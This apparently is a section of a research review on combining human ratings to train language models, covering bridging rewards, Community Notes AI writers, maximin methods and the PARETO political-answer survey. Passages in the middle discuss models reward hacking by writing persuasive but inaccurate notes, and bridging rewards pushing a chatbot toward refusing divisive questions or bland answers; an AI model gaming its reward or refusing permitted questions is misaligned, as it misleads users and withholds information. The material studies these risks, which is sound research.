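The rewards are on different scales, so a developer would normally adjust β for each. Even so, one-sided answers fare better under the intercept score than under maximin. With an evenly split panel and no penalties, the intercept score is an average across viewpoints, so "For" earns the same reward as an answer that both groups rate at 0.50. A developer who objects to this could apply maximin to the same predicted ratings.

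### Why the method predicts ratings first

Li and colleagues use a reward model that predicts ratings, though a simpler one would predict a note's intercept score directly. They don't argue for this choice at length, but the way Community Notes calculates scores provides several reasons for it.

The penalty in the scoring formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. A reward model trained on final scores would therefore partly learn which notes people see, and might favor notes on popular subjects. Individual ratings don't include this penalty.

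Predicting ratings also lets the developer choose the makeup of the panel. A simulated panel can contain equal numbers from each side, even if a note's actual ratings come mostly from one. This removes the advantage that the published settings leave to the larger group. The developer can also change the aggregation rule without retraining the reward model. Bakker and colleagues claim the same benefit for their system.

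There is also more data to learn from. One dataset described below contains 108,169 ratings of 2,946 notes, or about 37 per note. A model can learn less about language from many ratings of one note than from the same number spread over many notes, but the ratings do show which raters liked the note and which did not.

The drawback is that the reward now depends on predictions about particular kinds of people, which are likely to be least accurate for viewpoints with few raters. An error about a small group also matters more under maximin than under an average. MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a separate reward model for each group, has the same problem.

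### AI-written notes on X

One test of whether RLCF is worthwhile is how well language models can write for both sides without it. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 through January 2026. They prompted existing models without training them on a bridging reward. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it.

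The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 people. The figures below are the average share of a note's ratings that were "helpful".

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The AI notes did better than the human notes in all three groups, but their lead was about half as large among right-leaning raters as among left-leaning ones. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between individual notes and raters, the lead on the 0-to-1 rating scale is about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Another version of the model, which treats viewpoint as continuous, predicts higher ratings for human notes among raters to the right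 of about +0.55. The evidence that AI notes appeal more than human notes is therefore much stronger for the left and center than for the right.

X published 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human notes. But AI writers can write about a post only after enough users have flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes also received an average of 110 ratings, compared with 60 for AI notes, so the penalty lowered the AI notes' scores more. The publication rates therefore reflect a note's exposure as well as its quality.

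To separate the two, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, then reran the scoring algorithm. The AI notes averaged an intercept score of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. Of the AI notes, 2.40% reached the publication threshold, compared with 1.89% of the human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both shares are low because this comparison leaves only about eight ratings per note. Among notes with at least 30 ratings in the full data, X published about 28% of the AI notes and 27% of the human ones.

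AI notes have a small advantage over human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the remaining cases. AI notes were also longer, at 36 words against 27, and cited more sources, so their higher ratings may not come from wording that better suits a divided audience. Any test of RLCF would need to compare the trained model with one that is only prompted, since prompting alone already does about as well as human writers.

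### Models trained on Community Notes data

The closest documented case of such training comes from X. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the Community Writer in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that earned "helpful" status. One of its two writing models is CN Grok, a version of the Grok language model trained further on what people had previously found helpful.

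Miller and colleagues do not state the reward or the training algorithm. CN Grok might have learned from a predicted intercept score, or just from examples of successful notes. In February 2026, Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* quoted Keith Coleman of the Community Notes team on "continuous learning from community feedback", which could describe many training methods. No major developer appears to have published an account of training a general-purpose chatbot on a bridging reward.

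The Community Writer's results don't show how much the training helped either, because Miller and colleagues give no separate results for CN Grok and several other components affect which notes raters see. One model picks out posts likely to receive a successful note. Another, trained on Community Notes data, predicts whether a draft will earn "helpful" status and can reject it. A third monitors early ratings from three ranges of viewpoint and deletes notes that look unlikely to succeed.

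Choosing posts carefully can raise a writer's success rate without improving its notes. The Community Writer's selection model discards 83% of the posts in the largest feed of candidates. The feed includes 73.4% of the posts on which a human note earned "helpful" status before this step, and 55.8% after it. X also gives every AI writer a reason to be selective, because the number of notes a writer may publish each day rises with its hit rate, which is the share of its notes rated "helpful" minus the share rated "not helpful". A writer with a hit rate of 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may publish 500.

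A chatbot trained with a bridging reward could learn to avoid answering divisive questions. If both groups would rather read a polite refusal than the other side's argument, the reward would favor refusal.

### Persuasive but inaccurate answers

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained to maximize helpfulness scores might learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. This would be an example of reward hacking, in which training raises a score without improving what the score was supposed to measure.

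Approval from the other side is good evidence of accuracy only if opponents rarely approve of inaccurate texts. In the earlier hypothetical example, each opponent's approval multiplied the odds of accuracy by 5. Suppose the model learns a style during training that raises opponents' approval of inaccurate answers from 10% to 40%. Each approval would then multiply the odds by only 1.25, and it would take about seven approvals to provide as much evidence as one did before.

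Bridging gives some protection against errors that favor one side, because raters on the other side have a motive to notice them. But it doesn't protect against errors that neither side recognizes, such as an invented statistic that fits a balanced answer. Language models can also produce what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim, which makes such errors harder to catch.

Training can also favor answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good answers, and each predicted score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The answer with the highest predicted score will, on average, be about 0.18 worse than predicted. That error is larger than the 0.15 lead of "Balanced" over "For" on the expected intercept score. Reinforcement learning compares far more than 16 answers, so it has more chances to find ones that the reward model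 overrates.

Li and colleagues' main safeguard is to let only people decide which notes appear. They also suggest giving raters two AI assistants, one to attack the note and check its sources and the other to defend it. They acknowledge that these assistants could make the same mistakes as the writer. A chatbot would lack the main safeguard because its answers go straight to the user, without raters in between.

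Another remedy is to check accuracy separately from approval. One component of the Community Writer compares screenshots of a post's images or video with screenshots of the pages a note cites. If the note says that a photograph comes from an earlier event, the source must show the same photograph. A note that fails this check doesn't go to raters, however popular it might have been. If the developer instead added an accuracy score to the reward, enough predicted approval could outweigh a factual error.

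Accurate notes can also earn a low reward. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claims, and both human and AI writers proposed notes, but none earned enough agreement to appear. Training on ratings like these would push a model away from making such corrections.

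### Bland answers

A model can also win approval from both sides by saying very little. Li and colleagues expect that a model trained only on the predicted score would quickly settle on "a safe, bland optimum". They worry that notes would converge on one inoffensive style and crowd out more expressive human writing.

Suppose the running example had another answer, "Vague", which says only that the minimum wage is a complex issue on which reasonable people disagree. If both groups rate it at 0.70, it beats "Balanced" under mean ratings and all the bridging rules. With the expected intercept score as the reward and a β of 10, the policy would answer "Vague" 53% of the time and "Balanced" 32%. With a β of 50, it would answer "Vague" 92% of the time, so a lead of 0.05 in approval would be enough to remove most of the arguments from the model's answers.

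Bakker and colleagues found some evidence that a model can write for a divided group without resorting to vague statements. For some statements, they withheld one or two of the five members' opinions from the language model without telling anyone. The members whose opinions it hadn't seen agreed with the statement 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. If the statements had been vague enough to please anyone, leaving out a person's opinion should have made little difference. But this system only picked the best of 16 statements, and reinforcement learning would push much harder toward whatever earns approval.

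Li and colleagues suggest an extra reward for notes that are new in style, framing or research, with human-written notes as examples to learn from. They also propose grouping near-identical notes and showing raters a varied selection. A novelty reward needs its own limits because it could also reward nonsense, and a new style doesn't make an answer more informative.

Asking raters about more than approval would address vagueness more directly. Community Notes raters can already mark a note as missing key points, and a reward model could learn to predict that as well. Bakker and colleagues asked people to rate agreement and quality separately, though they caution that people may rate a statement's quality higher when they agree with it. Stray's question, whether an answer fairly represents the rater's own view, might work better for political answers. Someone who wants a higher minimum wage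 could find "Vague" acceptable but could hardly say that it presents the case for an increase.

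## Experiments that compare aggregation rules

Most of the differences between aggregation rules described so far come from theory and worked examples. Researchers can test how much the rule matters in practice by combining one set of human judgments in several ways and training a model on each version. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with five versions of the same ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*.

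### Five ways to combine the same ratings

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender. The researchers generated the answers with a model that had no safety filters, and sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

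The comparison of aggregation rules used only the five-point toxicity ratings. The researchers used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version of the data. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in these scores from before to after training.

| Method | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
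|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues do not describe making the five datasets equal in size, and they note that full consensus leaves fewer examples. Across the five qualities, raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, so full consensus would leave an estimated 260 of the 1,761 answers. Keeping every rating therefore provides about 21 times as many labels, and the weak result for full consensus may simply be due to a lack of data. A fairer test would also train models on 260 randomly chosen answers labeled by the other methods.

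Dataset size is a less likely explanation for the gap between averages and majority vote, since both give each answer one label. The small number of raters may matter more, since each answer had only about three, who chose among five options. If they choose "strongly disagree", "disagree" and "agree", no option has a majority, and the method picks one of the three at random. The average uses all three ratings and is closest to "disagree". Frequent ties would explain why majority vote did barely better than a single random rater.

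Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, and they conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging, which like majority vote replaces conflicting ratings with one label, did about as well as keeping them all. The advantage may therefore come from using everyone's rating, whether or not the training data preserve their disagreement.

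The rating scale and the training method also affected the results. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. When the researchers trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO reduced it by only 0.020. That gap is larger than the one between majority vote and keeping every rating.

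### Toxicity, fairness and consensus

A less toxic model is not necessarily fairer to different groups. The participants never rated the trained models' answers, so the experiment can't show whether liberals and conservatives, or women and men, would have found one version more acceptable than another. Two human experts checked 50 of the answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time on average. This agreement supports using the scores to measure toxicity, but a model that politely refused every request would also score well.

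Toxicity is also a poor choice for studying political division because liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in how they rated it, although men were less likely than women to rate an answer as toxic. The 85.3% figure counts any difference in ratings, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people choosing at random among five options would differ 96% of the time.

Much of the disagreement was within the political camps. Agreement on toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may also have been error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, points out that with three annotators, a 2–1 split could simply mean that one of them misread the post.

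Requiring full consensus differs from bridging because it ignores which groups the raters belong to. Suppose three raters drawn at random from a large pool that divides 60–40 compare a "For" answer with an "Against" answer, and each sides with their own group. All three agree 28% of the time, and in 77% of those cases they all belong to the larger group. Keeping only unanimous judgments would therefore turn a 60–40 split into a 77–23 split. A bridging algorithm would instead select answers that both groups like, even if individual ratings differ by a point.

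Keeping every rating preserves disagreement only in the training data. In the tests, each trained model gave one fixed answer to each prompt. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more generally that diversity-aware training can still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

### Training on one side's feedback

Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, with an equal number from each. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was emotionally aware. The share of emotionally aware answers was 4.9 percentage points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings of that quality than for models trained on conservatives'. The two sets of models did not differ significantly in toxicity.

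The survey suggests this is because liberals applied a stricter standard. The odds of a conservative giving the same answer a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher than for a liberal. But if GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to the liberals', models trained on liberals' ratings would score higher even if conservative users didn't find them any more emotionally aware.

On political questions, the choice of annotators can matter more. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) compares models trained on mostly Democratic feedback with models trained on mostly Republican feedback. The researchers left one of four policy areas out of training, then tested the models on that area. The paired models chose different answers to 39.8% of the questions in one prompt format and 33.7% in another.

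Some of those differences may not be partisan, so the researchers also measured how far each model's choices leaned toward the party that had trained it. In areas left out of training, Alibaba's Qwen model kept about two thirds of its partisan gap in one format and more than four fifths in the other. The effect was weaker and less consistent in other model families. If a model behaves like Qwen, an aggregation rule that favors one party on economic questions could also change the model's answers on foreign policy.

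### Maximin and small minorities

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a policy with the maximin rule and does not require the developer to know the groups in advance. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on its assigned annotators and repeats both steps. In each round of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

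The first experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. In the simulated preference data, an 80% majority wanted positive reviews and a 20% minority wanted short ones. Training on a single pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while maximin produced reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict is easy to resolve because one review can satisfy both groups, whereas an answer that argues for a higher minimum wage can't satisfy people who want it to argue against one.

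In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different preferences. With equal numbers from each group, a pooled reward model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 49%, slightly worse than guessing. At ten to one it fell only seven points further, to 42%.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers from before and after this training. By the smaller group's standards, the trained model won 45–46% of comparisons across three datasets with a ten-to-one pool, 52–54% with an evenly split pool, and 56–60% with maximin. By the larger group's standards, it also won slightly more often with maximin than with the ten-to-one pool.

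However, the annotators used for maximin were evenly split between the groups, so the closest comparison is with the evenly split pool. Balanced recruitment alone achieved between about half and four fifths of the improvement. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested maximin when the worst-off group is a small minority. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's preferences separately, so its estimate of a small group's preferences may be inaccurate, and giving that group priority then doesn't help much. In the paper's version of the film-review experiment, the minority's scores came close to the majority's only once the minority made up about 20% of the population.

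Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, still uses maximin but learns a common set of features from everyone's judgments and weights them separately for each group. If both groups like concise answers, for example, the majority's judgments help the model learn what the minority considers concise. The table shows the minority's average score in two simulated tasks, film reviews and school mathematics problems.

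| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

For comparison, a maximin policy with access to both groups' true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. Sharing features helped at every minority share for reviews, but for mathematics it helped only when the minority share was 10% or less. Above that, the minority did better with its own reward model.

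Both tasks were designed so that the groups shared a preference. In the review task, both groups valued brevity. In the mathematics task, both valued correct answers, but the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted step-by-step reasoning. Political camps may also both prefer clear and accurate answers. But SharedRep-RLHF doesn't allow negative weights, so a feature such as "argues for a higher minimum wage" can't raise an answer's score for one group and lower it for the other. The smaller camp would need a separate feature, learned mainly from its own few judgments.

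### Using reliability and disagreement in training

*RE-PO* (2025) tests reliability weighting with real annotators. The researchers estimated the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 annotators while training a model with DPO. They measured the results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares models' answers. After adjustment for answer length, the win rate was higher with reliability weighting than with ordinary DPO, rising from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B.

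The method estimated high reliability for most annotators and low reliability for a sizable minority. The benchmark scores don't show whether the second group was careless or had different tastes. Many disagreements in MultiPref were about things like length and layout. If the AI judge shares the majority's tastes on these, giving less weight to annotators with other tastes would raise the score.

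*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* also gives contested comparisons less influence. It measures agreement among reliable annotators, ignoring ties, on a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. If the measure is one minus the entropy of the split, a standard way to build such a scale, a comparison that splits annotators 90–10 gets a weight of 0.53 and one that splits them 60–40 gets 0.03. Comparisons as divided as those in the running example would then have almost no effect on training.

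Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, use disagreement differently. They keep contested comparisons at full strength and push the scores of uncontested pairs further apart. If k of n judges prefer the first answer, the margin is

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

and the penalty for each comparison becomes log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(preferred) + m)). The margin is 0 for an even split, 0.2 for a 60–40 split and 1 for a unanimous judgment. When the preferred answer leads by two points, a margin of 1 raises the penalty from 0.13 to 0.31, so training has more reason to widen the gap.

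Collecting several human judgments of every pair would have been expensive, so the researchers asked the Llama 3 70B model to judge each training pair ten times. They then tested the reward model on 150 new pairs. Three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each answer, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the reward model's prediction. The correlation between the two rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with more than one good answer and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer.

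The correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.66 on PRISM but fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on WebGPT and from 0.57 to 0.54 on a third dataset. Each dataset contributed only 25 pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.47 runs from about 0.1 to 0.7.

Repeated answers from one language model may also be a poor substitute for a divided public. The AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner about as often when people were divided as when they agreed. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can represent diverse preferences. They tested only the reward model and did not train a policy with it.

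### Voting rules and divided juries

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, compared four voting rules without training a new policy for each. Simulated jurors ranked several candidate answers to each question, and a voting rule picked the one to give the user. Each juror was a small reward model with its own weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and authority. Freedman simulated jurors with values from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and the questions covered gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

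The four rules usually picked the same answer in seven of the nine cases where all 30 jurors came from the same century, but in only one of the three cases where the jury mixed all three centuries. In the other two mixed-jury cases, plurality voting and instant-runoff voting, which rely on first choices, most often picked the 16th-century jury's favorite. The Borda count and Copeland's rule, which picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head votes, most often picked the 20th-century jury's favorite. The 20th-century jurors' values lay between those of the other two groups, so rules that use full rankings may have favored a compromise.

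Three questions are too few to show how often this would happen, and Freedman chose the values of each century by hand. Still, the result suggests that an experiment with a fairly uniform group of raters could understate how much the choice of rule matters.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained models with averaging, reliability weighting and bridging on the same politically polarized dataset. *RE-PO* compares reliability weighting with ordinary pooling on everyday requests, and the maximin experiments use simulated groups with different tastes in style. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also simulates its 60 raters, who prefer concise, detailed or technical answers.

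A suitable experiment would recruit people from both political camps and record who gave each rating. They would rate many of the same answers, including one-sided ones, because Bakker and colleagues found that the aggregation rule made little difference when every candidate answer was an attempt at consensus. The researchers could draw pools with the same number of ratings but different political splits. One pool should be as lopsided as 80–20, because at that split mean ratings and bridging select different answers in the running example.

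The experiment would need some questions with settled answers and some careless raters, because reliability weighting should do better than pooling under those conditions. The researchers would train the same starting model with each rule. Because the rewards are on different scales, they would also need to compare policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. The comparison should also include a model that is only prompted to be balanced.

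New raters from both camps would then judge the answers without knowing which rule had produced them, while separate checks measured accuracy and how often each model refused. The experiment would need many raters. If individual ratings on a 0-to-1 scale have a standard deviation of 0.3, reliably detecting a 0.05 difference in one camp's approval of two models requires about 560 independent ratings of each model from that camp. For comparison, Ali and colleagues' whole sample included 208 conservatives.

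## Effects on answers to political questions

The missing experiment would end with people from both camps judging a model's answers to political questions. Stray and colleagues ran this kind of survey on answers from existing chatbots and published the results as PARETO. They didn't train a model on the ratings, but the ratings show how much each side approves of each type of answer, which is the information most of the aggregation rules require.

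### The PARETO survey

The researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values more than facts, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue they picked one standard survey question, such as "Should abortion be legal?", and assigned participants to sides by their answers. A participant could therefore be on the conservative side of one issue and the liberal side of another.

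To get realistic prompts, the researchers lightly edited ten Reddit posts per issue. Some posts were neutral questions, and others were politically or emotionally charged in favor of one side. Each of the 200 prompts received eight answers, for a total of 1,600. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, all since replaced by newer models, each wrote a "default" answer with minimal instructions. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement.

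The participants were 7,434 people in the United States. Each stated a position on four randomly chosen issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 1. The table shows average approval across the 20 issues. The last column gives the number of issues on which each answer reached maximum equal approval, meaning the most balanced approval on the Pareto frontier.

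| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues with maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |

Both sides approved of the balanced answer almost as much as of an answer that argued their own case. Each side's approval was 0.06 lower for the balanced answer. When participants rated fairness instead of approval, the drop was 2% or less. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

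The balanced answers received more high scores than the one-sided answers, as well as fewer low ones. Across all seven statements, 42% of evaluations of balanced answers averaged 0.75 or more, compared with 34% for one-sided answers, and 4% averaged 0.25 or less, compared with 14%. Because the balanced answers contained actual arguments, these results offer some reassurance that rewarding cross-group approval need not lead to vague answers. However, the survey had no deliberately vague answer to compare them with.

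The average for each type of answer is based on about 3,700 evaluations, or roughly 1,860 per side if the sides were equal in size. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, a difference of 0.06 is about six times its standard error, while the difference between 0.68 and 0.69 could easily be due to chance. Results for single issues are much less certain. With about 93 evaluations per side, a difference between two answers has a margin of error of around 0.09.

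Even so, some issues clearly differ from the average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower for the balanced answer than for the liberal one. The balanced answers had the same format on every issue, so Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

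### Applying the rules to these averages

Stray and colleagues don't compare rules for training a model, so the following calculation is not theirs. It uses only their published averages. A developer who replaces the balanced answer with the conservative one gains 0.06 in approval from each conservative and loses 0.21 from each liberal. If p is the share of annotators on the conservative side, mean approval rises only when

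0.06 × p > 0.21 × (1 − p)

which requires p to be above 0.21/0.27, or about 78%. The liberal answer produces the same two differences, so its threshold is also about 78%. Because the published averages have only two decimal places, the true threshold for either could be anywhere from 74% to 81%.

| Answer | Mean approval, 60% conservative pool | Mean approval, 80% conservative pool | Product | Maximin |
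|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.684 | 0.682 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Conservative | 0.636 | 0.688 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Liberal | 0.582 | 0.526 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

In the running example, "For" has a higher mean rating than "Balanced" once group 1 makes up more than about 69% of the pool. The real averages favor the balanced answer more than the example does, because people rate an answer that takes their side only slightly higher than a balanced one. With a moderately uneven pool, mean ratings and the bridging rules would therefore select the same answer.

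Mean approval and maximin would still produce somewhat different policies. Suppose the three answers start out equally likely, β is 10 and the pool is 60% conservative. With mean approval as the reward, the policy gives the balanced answer 51% of the time, the conservative one 31% and the liberal one 18%. With maximin, it gives the balanced answer 80% of the time.

The 78% figure also depends on which answers are candidates. GPT's default answer scored 0.03 higher than the balanced answer among liberals and 0.08 lower among conservatives. If it were included, it would have higher mean approval than the balanced answer once liberals made up more than about 73% of the pool. No default answer scored higher than the balanced one among conservatives, so adding the defaults would not change the conservative threshold. A developer who generated candidates by ordinary sampling would have many answers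 that, like GPT's default, lean mildly to one side.

The threshold could be much lower on single issues. If the 26% drop on abortion means 0.26 on the approval scale, and liberals lose the average 0.21 when the conservative answer replaces the balanced one, the conservative answer would have the higher mean approval in any pool more than 45% conservative. If liberals lost 0.40 instead, the threshold would be 61%. Developers might recruit pools with either share of conservatives, so the choice between averaging and bridging probably matters most on issues like abortion, where people object to hearing the other side.

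The survey can't show what would happen if the developer collected comparisons, as most do, because each person rated only one answer per issue. Conservatives' average ratings, 0.74 for the conservative answer and 0.68 for the balanced one, are consistent with very different votes. In a pool that was 60% conservative, and where all liberals preferred the balanced answer, the conservative answer would win 60 to 40 if every conservative liked it more by 0.06. But if 40% of conservatives liked it more by 0.30 and the other 60% liked the balanced answer more by 0.10, the difference between the averages would be the same and the balanced answer would win 76 to 24.

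The ratings also cannot show what effect reliability weighting would have, because four answers per person are too few to estimate each person's reliability. A follow-up survey could address both gaps by showing each participant several answers to the same prompt.

### The lean of default answers

Liberals approved of four of the five default answers more than conservatives did. The gap was largest for GPT, at 0.12, and smallest for Claude, at 0.06. It must come mostly from the content or phrasing of the default answers, because conservatives rated the balanced answers almost as highly as liberals did. If the gap came mainly from conservatives trusting AI less, they would have rated the balanced answers lower too.

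Grok's average gap was only 0.01, partly because its leanings on different issues canceled out. Liberals liked its answers more than conservatives did on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, while conservatives liked them more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Both sides also liked Grok's answers less than the balanced ones. Grok's answers were on the Pareto frontier for only one of the 20 issues, compared with 17 for the balanced answers. A developer who judged answers by the average gap alone would have rated Grok's as highly as the balanced ones.

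The direction of the lean also varied by issue. On school vouchers and on constitutional protection for hate speech, most of the default answers did better with conservatives. Few participants consistently took the liberal or conservative side themselves, and their opinions on labor unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal-conservative divide. An algorithm that represents each person's politics with a single number, as Community Notes does, could therefore miss much of the disagreement on those issues.

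Approval was significantly lower when the prompt used charged language, especially for default answers. Many tests of political lean use carefully neutral survey questions, so they may make models look better than they would in real use. Annotators who see only neutral prompts would also give a reward model little information about how to answer angry ones.

A Washington Post test in June 2026 suggested a stronger lean. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked several models political questions. According to AInauten's news summary of the same title, the test limited answers to 30 words, and GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time.

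Thirty words leave room for little more than one argument, so the test partly measured which argument each model put first. PARETO's balanced answers took two paragraphs. But Gemini mentioned both sides within the thirty-word limit, so the limit alone doesn't explain GPT-5.5's result. The Decoder also cautions that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple, because some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus.

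### How much of the lean comes from annotators

A better aggregation rule can correct a model's political lean only if the lean came from the way annotators' judgments were combined. If the lean has another cause, the new rule may have little effect.

Annotators can give a model a political lean. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, models trained on mostly Democratic feedback and models trained on mostly Republican feedback gave different answers to a third or more of the questions. The researchers deliberately chose partisan feedback, so their result doesn't show that ordinary annotators caused the lean in PARETO.

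One way to look for the cause is to compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the version that its developer has trained further to follow instructions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) does this for two sizes of Llama 3.1 and for an open model called OLMo. Base models seldom answer yes or no when asked directly, so the researchers formatted their questions as a questionnaire. Instruction tuning had a small or moderate effect on most of the seven questions they examined, but in several cases it reversed the direction of the bias. For example, both sizes of Llama switched sides on a question about stay-at-home parenting.

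The small average effects suggest that much of the lean existed before annotators were involved, but the reversals show that later training can have a large effect on a particular issue. Neither result isolates the effect of annotators' preferences, because instruction tuning usually includes example answers as well as comparisons.

A cleaner design swaps the instruction data between models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this with models based on OLMo and on Google's T5, then measured their cognitive biases, or systematic errors of reasoning. The models' patterns of bias grouped more closely by base model than by instruction data. This is only indirect evidence about politics, because instruction data are rarely meant to teach a reasoning error but may well contain a developer's preferred way of handling abortion.

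The reward model can also have a political lean that doesn't come from its annotators. Developers usually build it from a language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that the reward model keeps some of that language model's values. If so, two developers who start from different language models could hire the same annotators, use the same aggregation rule and still get different scores for the same political answer.

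Such inherited values probably matter more on subjects where annotators provide little data, which usually include politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations, which found that 5.75% of US conversations on the Claude.ai app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. If a developer's training prompts had the same mix, 10,000 comparisons would include about 575 on political subjects and about 50 on elections, spread over many issues. To score most political answers, the reward model would have to extrapolate from what it had learned elsewhere.

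Training can then amplify a small political lean in the reward model, just as it amplifies any small difference in score. This would happen even with evenly balanced annotators and a bridging rule, so long as the reward model predicted the annotators' approval imperfectly.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a way to study this step by itself. The researchers train reward models on preference data with deliberately biased labels. For each prompt, they use each reward model to select the highest-scoring of several candidate answers, then fine-tune a policy on the selected answers to see whether the bias carries over. In related experiments, they add a term to the reward based on how conservative, rather than liberal, an answer's arguments are. The term's weight can be adjusted from slight to so large that the ordinary reward only breaks ties. By varying the weight, a developer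 could measure how much political lean in the reward produces a given lean in the answers.

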